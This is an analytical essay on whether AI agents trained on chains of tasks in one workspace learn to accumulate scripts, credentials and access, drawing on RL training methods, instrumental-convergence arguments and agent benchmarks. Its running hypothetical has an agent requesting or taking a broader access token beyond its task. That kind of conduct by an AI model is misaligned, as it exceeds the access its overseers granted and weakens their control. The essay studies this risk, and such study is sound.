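# Do AI Agents Trained on Successive Tasks in One Workspace Learn to Accumulate Tools and Access?

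## Agents, tasks and the argument in five premises

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps through tools such as a command line, a web browser or another program's interface. Developers train and test agents on tasks. Some now run the tasks in series, in one code repository or on one machine, so that whatever the agent made or obtained during an earlier task is still there for a later one. Making or obtaining these things takes effort immediately but helps only later, if at all. If training rewards that later benefit, an agent could learn to gather tools and access routinely, and could keep doing so even where it is unrewarded or forbidden.

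In a hypothetical example, a software team gives an agent ten maintenance tasks in one repository, which stores a project's code and its history. The first task is to fix a bug in how the program reads dates. To check the fix, the agent has to start a test database, set some configuration values and run two sets of tests in the right order. It can type these commands one by one, or save them in the repository as a script that it can run with a single command from then on. The agent also has an access token, a string of characters that gives it access to other systems. This token lets it read and change files in that one repository, which is all it needs to fix the date bug. But the agent could ask for a broader token that covers all the team's repositories and its cloud account, in case a later task requires it.

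If they work out, the script and the broader token would both be investments, because each takes effort in the current task and raises the expected reward in later ones. But the script only helps with running these tests, while a token that opens most of the team's systems could help with almost anything. Someone other than the agent should decide whether the agent has such a token.

### Learning from outcomes

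An agent's workspace is the set of files, programs, accounts and permissions it works with. A persistent workspace keeps what the agent did in one task when the next task begins. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague*, a survey of the field by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), treats persistence as part of what a workspace is and pairs the workspace with the "skill", a reusable procedure for a kind of task. According to the survey, this pairing turns a chatbot into something closer to a colleague. So the builders of such products want some accumulation.

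In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program or a judge scores the attempt, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one such training loop, run at Amazon. The coding agent has a single tool, which runs a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), and it may use the tool tens or hundreds of times on one task. When the agent stops, the training software copies the task's tests into the machine, runs them on whatever state the agent left behind, and returns a score of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

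That is an outcome reward. It depends only on the final state, not on the agent's account of its work or the steps it took. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, draws the same distinction in its definitions for testing agents. An agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists. In the ten-task case, an attempt that fixes the date bug in six commands scores 1. An attempt that fixes it in sixty, writing the test script along the way and leaving it in the repository, also scores 1. The script is part of the final state, but it doesn't affect the score because no test checks for it.

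Chang and colleagues prepare a virtual machine for each task, save a snapshot of it, start every attempt from a fresh copy of the snapshot and destroy the copy when the attempt ends. Restoring the workspace to a fixed starting state is called a reset. Resets are useful because sixteen attempts at one task are hard to compare unless they start from the same state. A reset also removes any scripts from one attempt before the next begins.

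An episode is the stretch of behaviour over which training adds up reward and credits it to the agent's actions. For the Amazon coding agent, an episode is one attempt at one task, but the same software can also join several rounds of conversation with a simulated user into a single episode. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a study of whether AI systems might feign good behaviour during training, warns that what an onlooker would naturally call an episode may not match the period over which training actively pressures the model to do well. Carlsmith calls that period the "incentivized episode". In the ten-task case, an onlooker would probably see ten episodes, but all ten tasks form a single incentivized episode if the trainers add up the reward from all of them and credit the sum to everything the agent did.

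### Scoring an attempt against its group

A score of 1 tells the optimiser little without something to compare it with. On an easy task nearly every attempt scores 1, and on a hard one a single success is news. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on mathematics, gets its comparison from the model's own attempts. The trainer has the model try the same task several times, scores each try, and subtracts the average of the group from each score. The result is the attempt's advantage. For attempt $i$ in a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$:

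$$A_i = r_i - \frac{r_1 + r_2 + \cdots + r_G}{G}$$

A positive advantage makes the actions in that attempt more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. The group average works as a baseline because it estimates the reward the model can expect on this task with its present behaviour (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026).

Suppose the trainers run the date bug in groups of four, and three attempts pass. The average is 0.75.

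| Attempt | What the agent did | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed the bug | 1 | +0.25 |
| 2 | Fixed the bug and wrote the test script | 1 | +0.25 |
| 3 | Fixed the bug and asked for a broader token | 1 | +0.25 |
| 4 | Broke another part of the program | 0 | −0.75 |

The original method also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread. Here that would turn +0.25 into about +0.58 and −0.75 into about −1.73. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that the division is left out because it can make training unstable when the spread is tiny, as it can be on very easy or very hard tasks. The variant without the division is called Dr. GRPO. Chang and colleagues left the division out when they trained a search agent, because a language model graded the answers and did not always give the same answer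 the same grade. In a paired comparison, the run without the division scored 55.8 to 64.8 on held-out questions over the course of training, against 49.7 to 58.7 for the run with it.

In the outcome-reward form of GRPO that *DeepSeekMath* describes, every word or piece of a word that the model produces in an attempt receives the same advantage. So in the table, writing the script and requesting the token each receive +0.25, although neither helped fix the date bug. Such accidental credit mostly cancels out over many groups, because attempts without a script pass just as often as attempts with one. Training will consistently favour writing scripts only if attempts that include them tend to score above their group's average.

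If all four attempts had passed, the average would have been 1 and every advantage zero. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate how often a group is unanimous, meaning that its attempts all pass or all fail. When each attempt passes with probability $p$, a group of $G$ is unanimous with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For an agent that passes nine times in ten, about 66% of groups of four are unanimous and provide no training signal, while a group that splits evenly gives the strongest signal. Chang and colleagues discard unanimous groups and sample replacements. They also remove beforehand the tasks that the agent reliably solves or never solves. The agent therefore learns from tasks that it solves only sometimes.

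### Many goals, the same means

The worry about the broader token is older than language-model agents. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", including a drive to acquire resources. He defined drives as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gave the idea its usual form and its name, instrumental convergence. He argued that some things raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. For example, a system built to prove theorems and a system built to sell shoes can both use money, computing power and access. Bostrom added that better technology has to be worth the effort of obtaining it, learning to use it and integrating it with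 what the agent already has. Agents with no easy way of gaining resources, he argued, may often do better not to pursue them at all.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that Bostrom's thesis conflates two claims: that certain means would help with many goals, and that agents will pursue those means. The second is much harder to establish because agents have several goals at once. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Likewise, an agent in the repository might have a use for the broader token and still not ask for it, if it also gives weight to staying within the access the team chose.

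Bostrom expects an agent to seek such means because it recognises what they are good for, and he thinks a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise this. He objects to Omohundro's word "drive" because filing a tax return serves many human goals, yet nobody would say that people have a drive to do it. An agent like the one Bostrom describes would ask for the broader token because it had worked out that nine more tasks were coming and that some of them would probably need it.

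Training could produce the same request without any of that reasoning. Suppose that over thousands of training attempts, those in which the agent asked for more access scored slightly above their group's average. Each time, the optimiser makes asking slightly more likely. By the end, the agent asks at the start of a task out of habit, and its processing need not represent the later tasks. Thorstad draws a related distinction between what training rewards and what the trained system internally optimises for, if anything.

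The team could not easily tell which of these agents it had by watching the ten tasks, but it might find out by telling the agent that the date bug is its only task. An agent that had reasoned its way to the request would no longer have a reason to make it, whereas a reinforced habit could well persist. An agent could also be a mixture of the two, since training can reinforce the reasoning itself. It may come to write "this will be useful later" in its notes because attempts containing that thought did well.

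### The five premises

The argument that agents trained on successive tasks will learn to accumulate tools and access, including where they should not, rests on five premises, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

1. What an agent makes or obtains in one task is there in later ones. In the ten-task case, the script is still in the repository when task two begins and the broader token still works. A reset between tasks would remove the script, and an expiry date could end the token even if nobody reset anything.

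2. Building it pays over the sequence. The agent spends extra commands on the script once and saves a few each time it runs the tests. If the other nine tasks turn out to be corrections to the documentation, with no tests to run, the script never earns back what it cost.

3. Training credits the builder with the later reward, so that the agent learns to build. This depends on how the trainers draw the episode. They may score each task separately, in which case a success in task six adds nothing to the score of the attempt at task one that produced the script. Other methods, SAGE among them, train agents on chains of tasks so that the later benefit can count.

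4. With varied tasks, general means pay better than special tools. General means are things useful for most tasks, such as access rights, credentials, money or computing power. Let task two be in another programming language and task three in a spreadsheet, and the test script is worthless while the broad token may still open a door. Alexander Turner and his co-authors have a measure for this sort of worth, POWER, which averages the best achievable return from a state over many possible goals. The premise would be false of a workplace where every task arrives with the access it needs, since extra access would then sit idle.

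5. What the agent has learned carries over to settings where nobody rewards it or allows it. Some other team gives the trained agent one short job and tells it to stay inside one folder, and it asks for the broad token anyway, or finds one lying about and uses it. But the agent may have picked up something much narrower in training, for instance to write test scripts in repositories that resemble the ones it trained on.

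How much risk remains when a premise fails depends on which premise it is. If the first three hold and the last two fail, the agent writes useful scripts and leaves the token alone, which most software teams would welcome. Failure of the third premise removes less risk than it seems to, because an agent that can reason about the nine tasks ahead can ask for the token now even if it was never rewarded for building. To do so, it needs a goal that the later tasks serve and reason to expect that the token will last and help.

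## What carries over from one task to the next

The people who run a series of tasks choose what to keep and what to wipe between tasks. Several environments that their designers call continual or persistent wipe the things an agent could accumulate.

### Four kinds of carry-over

In the ten-task repository, four sorts of thing could outlast the date bug:

- notes or memory, such as the knowledge that the test database must start before the tests, which the agent has because the old conversation is still in view or because it wrote the fact down
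- files and code, such as the test script
- accounts and permissions, such as the broader token
- the state of a simulated world, if there is one. Some environments contain money, stock, customers or colleagues, all played by software. An agent that overspends in one task may then have a smaller budget in the next, and a simulated colleague may remember a broken promise.

The categories overlap a little. An agent that can still see its old conversation can recreate a deleted script with a single command, so it keeps much of the script's value. A script that survives is of little use to an agent that has forgotten it and doesn't look for it.

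### Knowledge without files

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, set out to measure whether agents improve with experience. Their benchmark has six series of related tasks. In the software series, an agent fixes 19 real bugs, nine in a Python project called tablib and then ten in another called tenacity. Each bug arrives in a fresh container, a sealed-off copy of a machine, which holds the project as it stood before its human developers fixed that bug. The agent types commands and submits a change, and hidden tests decide whether the change works. A fix submitted at step $s$ earns

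$$r = 1 - \frac{s - 1}{40}$$

and a failure earns 0. A fix at the first step therefore earns 1, and a fix at step 21 earns 0.5. Unlike the pass-or-fail score for the date bug, this one pays for speed, so a script that saved a few commands on every bug would raise the total. But the script disappears with its container. (Asawa and colleagues describe the terminal environment of this series as persistent in their overview, while their detailed description has a new container for each issue.)

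An agent can carry over knowledge, such as where the main source file is, which test command works, and how the maintainers like their fixes. To measure how much this knowledge helps, Asawa and colleagues run each agent in two ways. The "stateful" version remembers the earlier bugs, while the "stateless" version treats every bug as its first. The totals below are out of 19.

| Model | How it remembers | Stateless | Stateful |
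|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | ACE, a playbook that it updates after each bug | 10.00 | 11.58 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, software that extracts and retrieves memories | 8.13 | 11.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Whole conversation | 8.88 | 10.36 |
| GPT-5.4 | Whole conversation | 9.45 | 10.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Whole conversation | 7.05 | 9.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 8.25 | 8.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 7.88 | 8.77 |
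| GPT-5.4 | Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | 8.25 | 7.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Whole conversation | 7.75 | 7.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | 8.43 | 7.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | 5.90 | 6.63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Whole conversation | 6.68 | 5.13 |

Eight of the twelve did better with memory and four did worse. The average gain over the whole series is 0.64 points, equivalent to saving a little over one step per bug. GPT-5.4 with Mem0 gained the most, 2.98 points, or about six steps per bug if all of the gain came from speed.

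Even these differences are uncertain. The five agents running on GPT-5.4 scored from 8.13 to 10.00 without memory. Some of that spread may be real, since the software around the model differs. But Asawa and colleagues ran each stateless agent only once, and their error margins for the gain match those for the stateful score, so the margins leave out chance variation in the stateless run. Remembering a codebase seems to help some agents a bit. The series can't show whether building something for later bugs would help, because nothing an agent builds for one bug is kept for the next.

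Joshi, Chowdhury and Uysal (2025) had earlier made the same choice in *SWE-Bench-CL*. They arranged 273 bug-fixing tasks from eight Python projects into one sequence of 19 to 50 tasks per project. The software resets the repository before each task but keeps a memory of past attempts. This memory stores a summary of each attempt, including whether it succeeded, and the most relevant ones are put at the top of the next prompt. The scoring scheme covers the share of tasks solved, how much an agent forgets and how much earlier tasks help with later ones.

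In the first results, pass rates mostly stayed below 8.5%, and agents with memory did about as well as agents without it or slightly worse. Joshi and colleagues blame the testing software, which did not fit the versions of the code in their tasks, and consider the results too unreliable to support conclusions. Since nearly every attempt failed, the memory would have held mostly failures. When they put an unrelated bug and its fix in front of a prompt, the model's answer changed substantially (by 0.45 on average, where 0 means no change in the direction of the text's numerical representation). They take this as a warning that irrelevant memories can mislead an agent. The worry is reasonable, but they measured how far the answers moved, not whether they got worse.

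### When the files stay

One series in *Continual Learning Bench* does keep the workspace. The agent forecasts demand for a fictional furniture retailer with three stores, once for each of twelve years. Each year it receives the past year's sales for only one store, because the retailer's data system deletes older exports. Asawa and colleagues leave the workspace in place so that the agent can keep code and even trained models. In their sample session, the agent runs one script to add the new figures to its growing table, a second to fit a statistical model to the whole table, and a third to make the forecasts.

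All twelve agents did better with their history than without it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad went from 4.28 to 10.07 out of 12, and the average gain was 3.77. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the scripts and saved tables, because the stateful agents kept their memory as well as their files, and no condition tested files without memory. Memory alone can produce gains of this size. In another series, the agent tracks which radio channels are in use over 90 scans and needs only a record of what it has already seen. GPT-5.4, with its whole conversation in view, went from 19.76 to 46.20 out of 90 in that series.

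Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSWE*, come closer to the ten-task repository. They assembled 100 task chains from 54 Python projects, with 304 bugs in total. All but three of the chains are three bugs long, and the bugs in a chain touch overlapping files, functions or classes. Seven models worked through the chains under three conditions:

- Before each bug, the software resets the container and applies the human developers' fixes for the earlier bugs in the chain.
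- Nobody resets the container, so the second bug starts from whatever the agent left behind after the first, but the agent begins a new conversation each time.
- Nobody resets the container, and the agent keeps its conversation too.

The models solved 58.9% of the bugs on average with resets and 36.5% without them. Keeping the conversation as well raised the second figure only to 36.9%. The lack of resets did more harm later in the chain. With resets, GPT-5.5 solved 61% of first bugs, 70% of second bugs and 76% of third bugs, so the later bugs were not inherently harder. Without resets, it solved 63%, 41% and 28%.

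The changes the agents left behind therefore hindered later work more than they helped it. Jin and colleagues examined 663 failures on second and third bugs, all from agents that kept the full record of their current conversation. In 318 of them, the same model had solved the same bug from the clean starting point. Among failures traced to a single shared file, an incomplete earlier fix was the cause about nine times as often as one that had changed too much. For example, the human fix for one bug covered five files, but the agent edited only the two named in the bug report, and a later bug depended on the rest.

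This comparison is less favorable to persistence than one against an untouched repository would be, because the agents in the reset condition started with correct fixes for all the earlier bugs. Jin and colleagues also chose chains with overlapping code, where an earlier mistake is most likely to matter, and kept only those in which a test model could solve more than half of the bugs from the clean state. And since bugs are scored only as solved or unsolved, a time-saving script would help only an agent that was about to hit the limit of 100 turns or 30 minutes.

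With the simplest of the three agent designs, the average cost of a chain fell from $6.00 to $5.60 for GPT-5.5 and from $1.80 to $1.70 for Claude Opus 4.7 when the container was not reset, but rose from $1.30 to $1.40 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. There is no sign in these costs that agents were equipping themselves for later bugs. They also had little reason to, since only two more bugs were coming and nobody had told them what those were.

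*π-BENCH* (2026) has longer chains of tasks, mostly office work. Five simulated users, including a pharmacist and a law trainee, each give the agent 20 tasks, one per session. The sessions share a workspace, so drafts, data and finished documents can stay where the agent put them, and the agent may also consult a memory of earlier sessions. The paper calls each run of 20 sessions an "episode", though no training reward accumulates over it. The shopping and other apps come from AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that researchers have also used for training.

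The users begin with vague requests and hold back some of what they want. Each agent is scored on completeness, the share of checklist items it satisfies, and on proactivity, the share of the user's unstated wishes it fulfils or asks about before the user brings them up. The nine models averaged between 52.1% and 67.6% on completeness and between 43.1% and 67.0% on proactivity.

Each user's tasks include six groups of two or three that depend on each other. To measure the effect of this history, the researchers tested the last task in each group without the sessions before it. Across the three models they tried, proactivity fell by 9.5 points on average, with GPT-5.4 dropping from 78.5% to 64.9%, while completeness fell by only 2.5 points. So the history mainly spared the user from repeating things like a file format or a naming convention. Completeness fell so little partly because the simulated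 user eventually supplies any requirement the agent misses. As with the furniture forecasts, removing a session removes both its files and the agent's memory of it.

### Simulated companies

An agent can accumulate more in a company than in a repository, including budgets, contacts, reputation and access to other departments' systems. In *CORPGEN* (2026), Jaye, Kumankumah and colleagues at Microsoft built software for "digital employees" that have a fixed identity, monthly and daily plans, and a memory that lasts from one simulated workday to the next. But each of their experiments fit within a single day. They gave an agent about 12, 23, 35 or all 46 of their tasks, in programs such as Excel, Word and PowerPoint, in one session of up to six hours. They scored the agent by the share of tasks for which its output files matched reference files.

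OpenAI's computer-use model completed two of 12 tasks (16.7%) at the lightest load and four of 46 (8.7%) at the heaviest. Jaye and colleagues call this kind of decline catastrophic, but these counts are small. With the CorpGen software around it, the same model completed 16.3% of tasks at the heaviest load.

A form of skill library produced the largest gain. When a task succeeds, the software condenses the steps into a short demonstration, and it later shows the agent the demonstrations most like its current task. In a separate comparison over all 46 tasks, adding this feature (together with feedback from an automated judge) raised completion from 8.7% to 15.2%, or from four tasks to seven. But the software adds to the library after every success, so the agent never decides to build it and gives up nothing to do so. Stored experience can evidently improve results without any investment by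 the agent, so improvement over a series of tasks is not enough to show that the agent has learned to invest.

For *WorkWorlds*, Hua and Lian (2026) reconstructed a pharmaceutical company from a real company's records before adding any tasks. The agent takes the seat of a particular employee on a particular date and sees what that employee could see, which for some seats is 775 files. The company is persistent only in that it has a past, which is other people's work, and the agent adds nothing lasting to it. Every run starts from the same fixed state, so two tasks that share a seat must begin with identical workspaces, and the software compares digital fingerprints of the files to make sure of this. Permissions come with the seat, so an agent can't earn wider ones for a later task.

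The experiment measured how much easier a task is when an expert picks out the relevant files beforehand. Three agents attempted eight tasks, for 192 runs. They met 68.0% of the grading criteria with the employee's full set of files and 76.7% with the expert's selection, which typically had nine files. When agents found the evidence they needed, they passed about equally often with either set (84.2% and 82.7%). An agent would also need to find things in a large, cluttered workspace to benefit from its own old scripts, so the result has some bearing on accumulation even though nothing accumulated in the experiment.

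Hua and Lian contrast their company with two others. The Agent Company simulates a software firm with internal websites, code repositories, chat and simulated coworkers, and EnterpriseOps-Gym provides databases, tools and policies for eight areas of business. According to Hua and Lian, each uses the same infrastructure for all its tasks but creates or resets the environment for every task. If so, an agent could file a document in the first task and find no trace of it in the second, even though the company has the same name and website. Hua and Lian did not test this claim, which they make while explaining what is new about their own benchmark.

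Designers of simulated worlds often reset money between tasks, although it is the easiest thing to carry over. In the poker series of *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa and colleagues reset both players to 1,000 chips at the start of each of the 120 hands to make the hands comparable. An agent can carry over what it has learned about its opponent, but not its winnings.

Vending-Bench, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, takes the opposite approach. An agent runs a vending-machine business over many simulated days, ordering stock from suppliers by email and setting prices, and is scored on the money it ends up with. Cash wasted early is unavailable later, and a good supplier is worth keeping. Investment is the job itself, since the agent has to buy stock before it can sell any. But because this is one long task with one final score, a good result would show that an agent can manage a business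 over time, not whether it would equip itself for a series of separate jobs.

### From tests to training

The setups with real chains of tasks differ most in whether the agent's files survive.

| Setup | Tasks in a row | Agent keeps its notes or memory | Agent keeps its files |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Continual Learning Bench*, software series | 19 | Yes | No |
| *Continual Learning Bench*, furniture series | 12 | Yes | Yes |
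| *SWE-Bench-CL* | 19 to 50 | Yes | No |
| *ChainSWE*, without resets | 3 to 5 | In one condition | Yes |
| *π-BENCH* | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| *CORPGEN*, as tested | 12 to 46, all given at once | Yes | Yes |
| *WorkWorlds* | 1 | No | No |

The first premise, that things carry over, therefore holds in some of these environments and fails in others with very similar descriptions. The setups that keep files can provide evidence about the test script, but none of these experiments provides evidence either way about accounts and permissions, such as the token. None lets an agent gain wider access during one task and then checks whether it uses that access in the next.

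All of them are also tests, and running a test doesn't change the model. Joshi and colleagues suggest that developers could train a model on their sequences in order, and Asawa and colleagues hope that others will add methods that update a model during the test. The habits a model learns depend on what happens between tasks in training, and the published examples suggest that developers reset the environment. Chang and colleagues at Amazon start every attempt from a fresh copy of the machine. Jin and colleagues list SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks that its makers intended for training, among those that give each issue a new container and conversation.

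These examples may not be typical. The papers on these benchmarks do not identify the environments in which OpenAI, Anthropic or Google trained the tested models, and a score doesn't show whether a model was trained in persistent workspaces. A developer could train on long chains of tasks without publishing that it did, so the shortage of published cases is weak evidence that nobody does it.

A model trained only with full resets has never found one of its own old scripts. If it writes scripts for later tasks anyway, it must have a reason other than having reused them before, such as imitation of the human programmers in its training data or an explicit plan. Once a company deploys the model in a real repository, its scripts stay there until somebody deletes them. Access can outlast even a reset. Wiping the container deletes the agent's copy of an access token, but the service that issued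 the token will still accept it until it expires or someone revokes it, and the agent may have kept another copy in its notes.

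## When building a tool pays for itself

A script that survives until the next task is worth writing only if it later saves more effort than it took to write. The second premise is that building tools saves effort overall across the sequence of tasks, and whether this is true depends on effort that is easy to overlook.

### What counts as an investment

An investment takes extra work in the current task and raises expected reward in later ones. The natural baseline for measuring both effects is completing the current task properly in the fewest commands. In the ten-task repository, that is the six-command fix to the date bug. An agent that also writes the test script takes sixty commands, 54 more than the baseline, and gains whatever the script adds to its expected reward in the other nine tasks. The script is an investment even if the agent writes it out of habit, and it is a bad one if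 it saves fewer than 54 commands.

Ordinary good work also helps later tasks. In *ChainSWE*, for example, incomplete fixes hindered later tasks. But an agent that fixes a bug completely is only doing the current task properly, so any extra edits this takes are part of the baseline.

Tidying up also belongs in the baseline, because an investment has to make later tasks easier than they would have been if the agent had made no mess. An agent that stops the test database and deletes its temporary files spends effort that may save it trouble later, but it only returns the workspace to the condition it would have been in without the mess.

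A useful script left in the workspace may also have taken no extra work. Suppose the agent has to run the tests so many times while fixing the date bug that the script saves commands before the bug is fixed. The script would have been worth writing even if no more tasks were coming, and its later usefulness is a by-product. So a researcher who finds twenty scripts in a workspace can't tell how many were investments in later tasks without knowing how much extra work each one took.

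### The break-even rule

Let $c$ be the cost of building a tool, $s$ the saving each time the agent uses it, $p$ the chance that a given later task calls for it, $m$ the upkeep per task and $n$ the number of tasks left. The agent should build if

$$n(ps - m) > c$$

For example, suppose the script takes 30 minutes to write and saves 10 minutes per use, half of the later tasks need it, and upkeep averages one minute per task. The expected gain is then 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 minutes per later task, so it takes eight later tasks to recover the 30 minutes. In the ten-task repository, the script is therefore worth writing only during the first or second task.

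Modest changes in the assumptions move the threshold a long way:

| Change from the example | Expected gain per task | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 minutes | 8 |
| Each use saves 20 minutes | 9 minutes | 4 |
| Building takes 60 minutes | 4 minutes | 16 |
| Three tasks in ten need the script | 2 minutes | 16 |
| Upkeep is 4 minutes per task | 1 minute | 31 |

If upkeep is at least as large as $ps$, no number of tasks is enough.

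The rule counts a minute saved in the ninth task as fully as one saved in the second. Now multiply the gain from each later task by a further 0.8, so that the next task counts for 0.8 of its gain, the one after for 0.64, and so on. Even if the tasks never end, the total is

$$4\,(0.8 + 0.8^2 + 0.8^3 + \cdots) = 4 \times \frac{0.8}{1 - 0.8} = 16 \text{ minutes}$$

This is less than the 30 minutes the script cost, so building never pays. With these numbers the factor would have to be above about 0.88 before any sequence, however long, could repay the script. Such a factor can stand for a real risk: if there is a one-in-five chance before each task that somebody resets the workspace, the script's expected gains shrink in exactly this way. (Some training objectives also contain a discount factor.)

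### Robots that plan for the next task

To use the rule, an agent needs some idea of what is coming. Researchers in robotics have studied this problem for household robots, which receive one task at a time in a home that nobody resets. A conventional planner finds the cheapest way to do the current task and ignores the state in which it leaves the room. Dhakal, Talukder and Stein (2023), in *Anticipatory Planning*, had the planner choose the end state $s'$ that completes the current task at the lowest value of

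$$C(s_0, s') + \sum_{\tau} P(\tau)\, V_{\tau}(s')$$

Here $C(s_0, s')$ is the cost of getting from the present state $s_0$ to $s'$, $P(\tau)$ is the probability that the next task is $\tau$, and $V_\tau(s')$ is the cost of doing that task from $s'$. The sum is the expected cost of one next task. Computing it while planning would require solving every possible next task from every candidate end state, so the robot uses a neural network trained on solved examples to estimate it.

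In one example, the robot has to clear a white block out of the way. The conventional planner puts it in the blue region, where the next task needs another block to go. The anticipatory planner uses slightly more effort to put it somewhere harmless. Much of what such a planner does is like this, closer to avoiding a mess than to building anything. *Anticipatory Planning for Performant Long-Lived Robot in Large-Scale Home-Like Environments* (Talukder, Arnob and Stein, 2024) gives an example that is plainly an investment. Asked to serve water at a desk, the robot washes and fills a jar instead of just filling a cup, which takes longer but also completes part of a likely later task.

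An anticipatory planner looks only one task ahead, which is the same as setting $n$ to 1 in the break-even rule. It would never write the 30-minute script, because the script's expected gain on the next task is 4 minutes. It makes only small investments for which it recovers the time almost at once, though it makes many of them over a long sequence.

A robot with no assigned task can still improve its surroundings, which Dhakal and his co-authors call preparation. It looks for the state with the lowest expected cost for the next task, but the formula omits the cost of reaching that state. The published savings from preparation therefore leave out the equivalent of $c$. The break-even cost of preparation is the total extra saving it brings to an anticipatory planner over the whole sequence. The last column of the table gives this break-even cost as a multiple of the conventional planner's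 average cost per task. The obstacle and cabinet results come from *Anticipatory Task and Motion Planning* (Dhakal, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024).

| Simulation | Tasks in a row | Saving from anticipation | Saving with preparation too | Most that preparation could cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving blocks | 10 | 5% | 11% | 0.6 tasks |
| Homes | 20 | 5.4% | 40.6% | 7.0 tasks |
| Restaurants | 40 | 31.5% | 42.5% | 4.4 tasks |
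| Reaching objects among movable obstacles | 20 | 32.7% | 83.1% | 10.1 tasks |
| Loading and unloading a cabinet | 10 | 16.7% | 22.3% | 0.6 tasks |

So preparation can take a lot of effort and still save work overall in the homes and among the obstacles, but it has to take very little with the blocks or the cabinet. Talukder and colleagues attribute the small gain from anticipation in homes to the tasks, which only involve moving objects from place to place and so rarely interfere with each other. In the restaurants, where the robot also washes, serves and makes coffee, one task affects the next much more.

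The obstacle simulation also shows that investment can end. The average cost per task was 56.1 for the conventional planner and 37.8 for the anticipatory one, but after preparation it was 9.5 for both. By then the robot could reach every object without moving another. The anticipatory planner stopped rearranging things because doing more would have raised the total cost, so an agent that invests only when that lowers total cost doesn't accumulate without limit.

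All these robots learned to estimate how much effort tasks would take by training on the same distribution of tasks that they later faced, an advantage that a coding agent usually lacks. Talukder and colleagues acknowledge that a deployed robot may meet tasks it has never seen. A coding agent may have little basis for guessing how many of the next nine tasks will need the test script.

### Tools that language models write

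Early evidence on language models was encouraging. In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4, then an expensive model, wrote a Python function for a type of puzzle from three examples and checked it on three more. The much cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo then used the function on 240 other puzzles of that type. Its accuracy rose from 66.4% to 79.7% on a logic puzzle and from 18.9% to 100% on finding a time when everyone can meet.

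Their cost comparison is a break-even rule of its own. If a call to the strong model costs $C$, a call to the weak one costs $c_w$, and making the tool takes $k$ strong calls, then the tool is cheaper than giving all $n$ puzzles to the strong model when

$$kC + n c_w < nC$$

GPT-4 cost over 15 times as much per call as GPT-3.5 Turbo. At exactly 15 times, a tool that takes ten calls to make pays for itself by the eleventh puzzle. Failed attempts raise that number. On the logic puzzle, GPT-4 produced a working tool in only three of five tries. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced none, mostly because its functions worked only on the examples. Still, Cai and colleagues used 240 puzzles of one type, which made $p$ equal to 1 and $n$ large, so the cost of building hardly mattered. The saving comes from handing the work to a cheaper model, which an agent working alone in a repository can't do.

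*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) tested a library on more varied tasks in the video game Minecraft. GPT-4 sets itself tasks and writes a program for each one. The software stores the program once another copy of GPT-4 judges that the task is complete, and retrieves the five most relevant programs for each new task. The library made little difference to the easiest goals. The agent needed 6 rounds of prompting to get wooden tools with the library and 7 without, and 11 rounds to get stone tools with it and 9 without. Iron tools took 21 rounds with the library and 29 without. Wang and colleagues then moved the agent to a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four unfamiliar tasks, which took 18 to 21 rounds on average with the library and 26 to 36 without.

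There were only three runs per condition, but the pattern makes sense because reusing old programs can save more work on harder tasks. It is less clear whether the agent put in extra effort to build tools for later tasks. It had to write each program anyway to complete the task at hand, so the stored copy is largely a by-product. Only the instruction to make the code "generic and reusable" required extra work, and Wang and colleagues did not measure how much.

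*What Are Tools Anyway?* (2024), a survey, examined whether the gains from tools justify the computation. It compared two tool-making methods, CRAFT and CREATOR, and which one needed less computation depended on whether the total included the computation used for initial training.

### Self-written and human-written skills

The newest measurements are less favourable to agents that write their own tools. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills, which are folders of written instructions and sometimes scripts. Across 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and agent software, skills that human experts had selected raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. For three of the combinations, the agent also wrote its own skills. One session studied the task and wrote the skills under instructions not to solve it, and a fresh session then attempted the task with only those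 skills.

| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-selected skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

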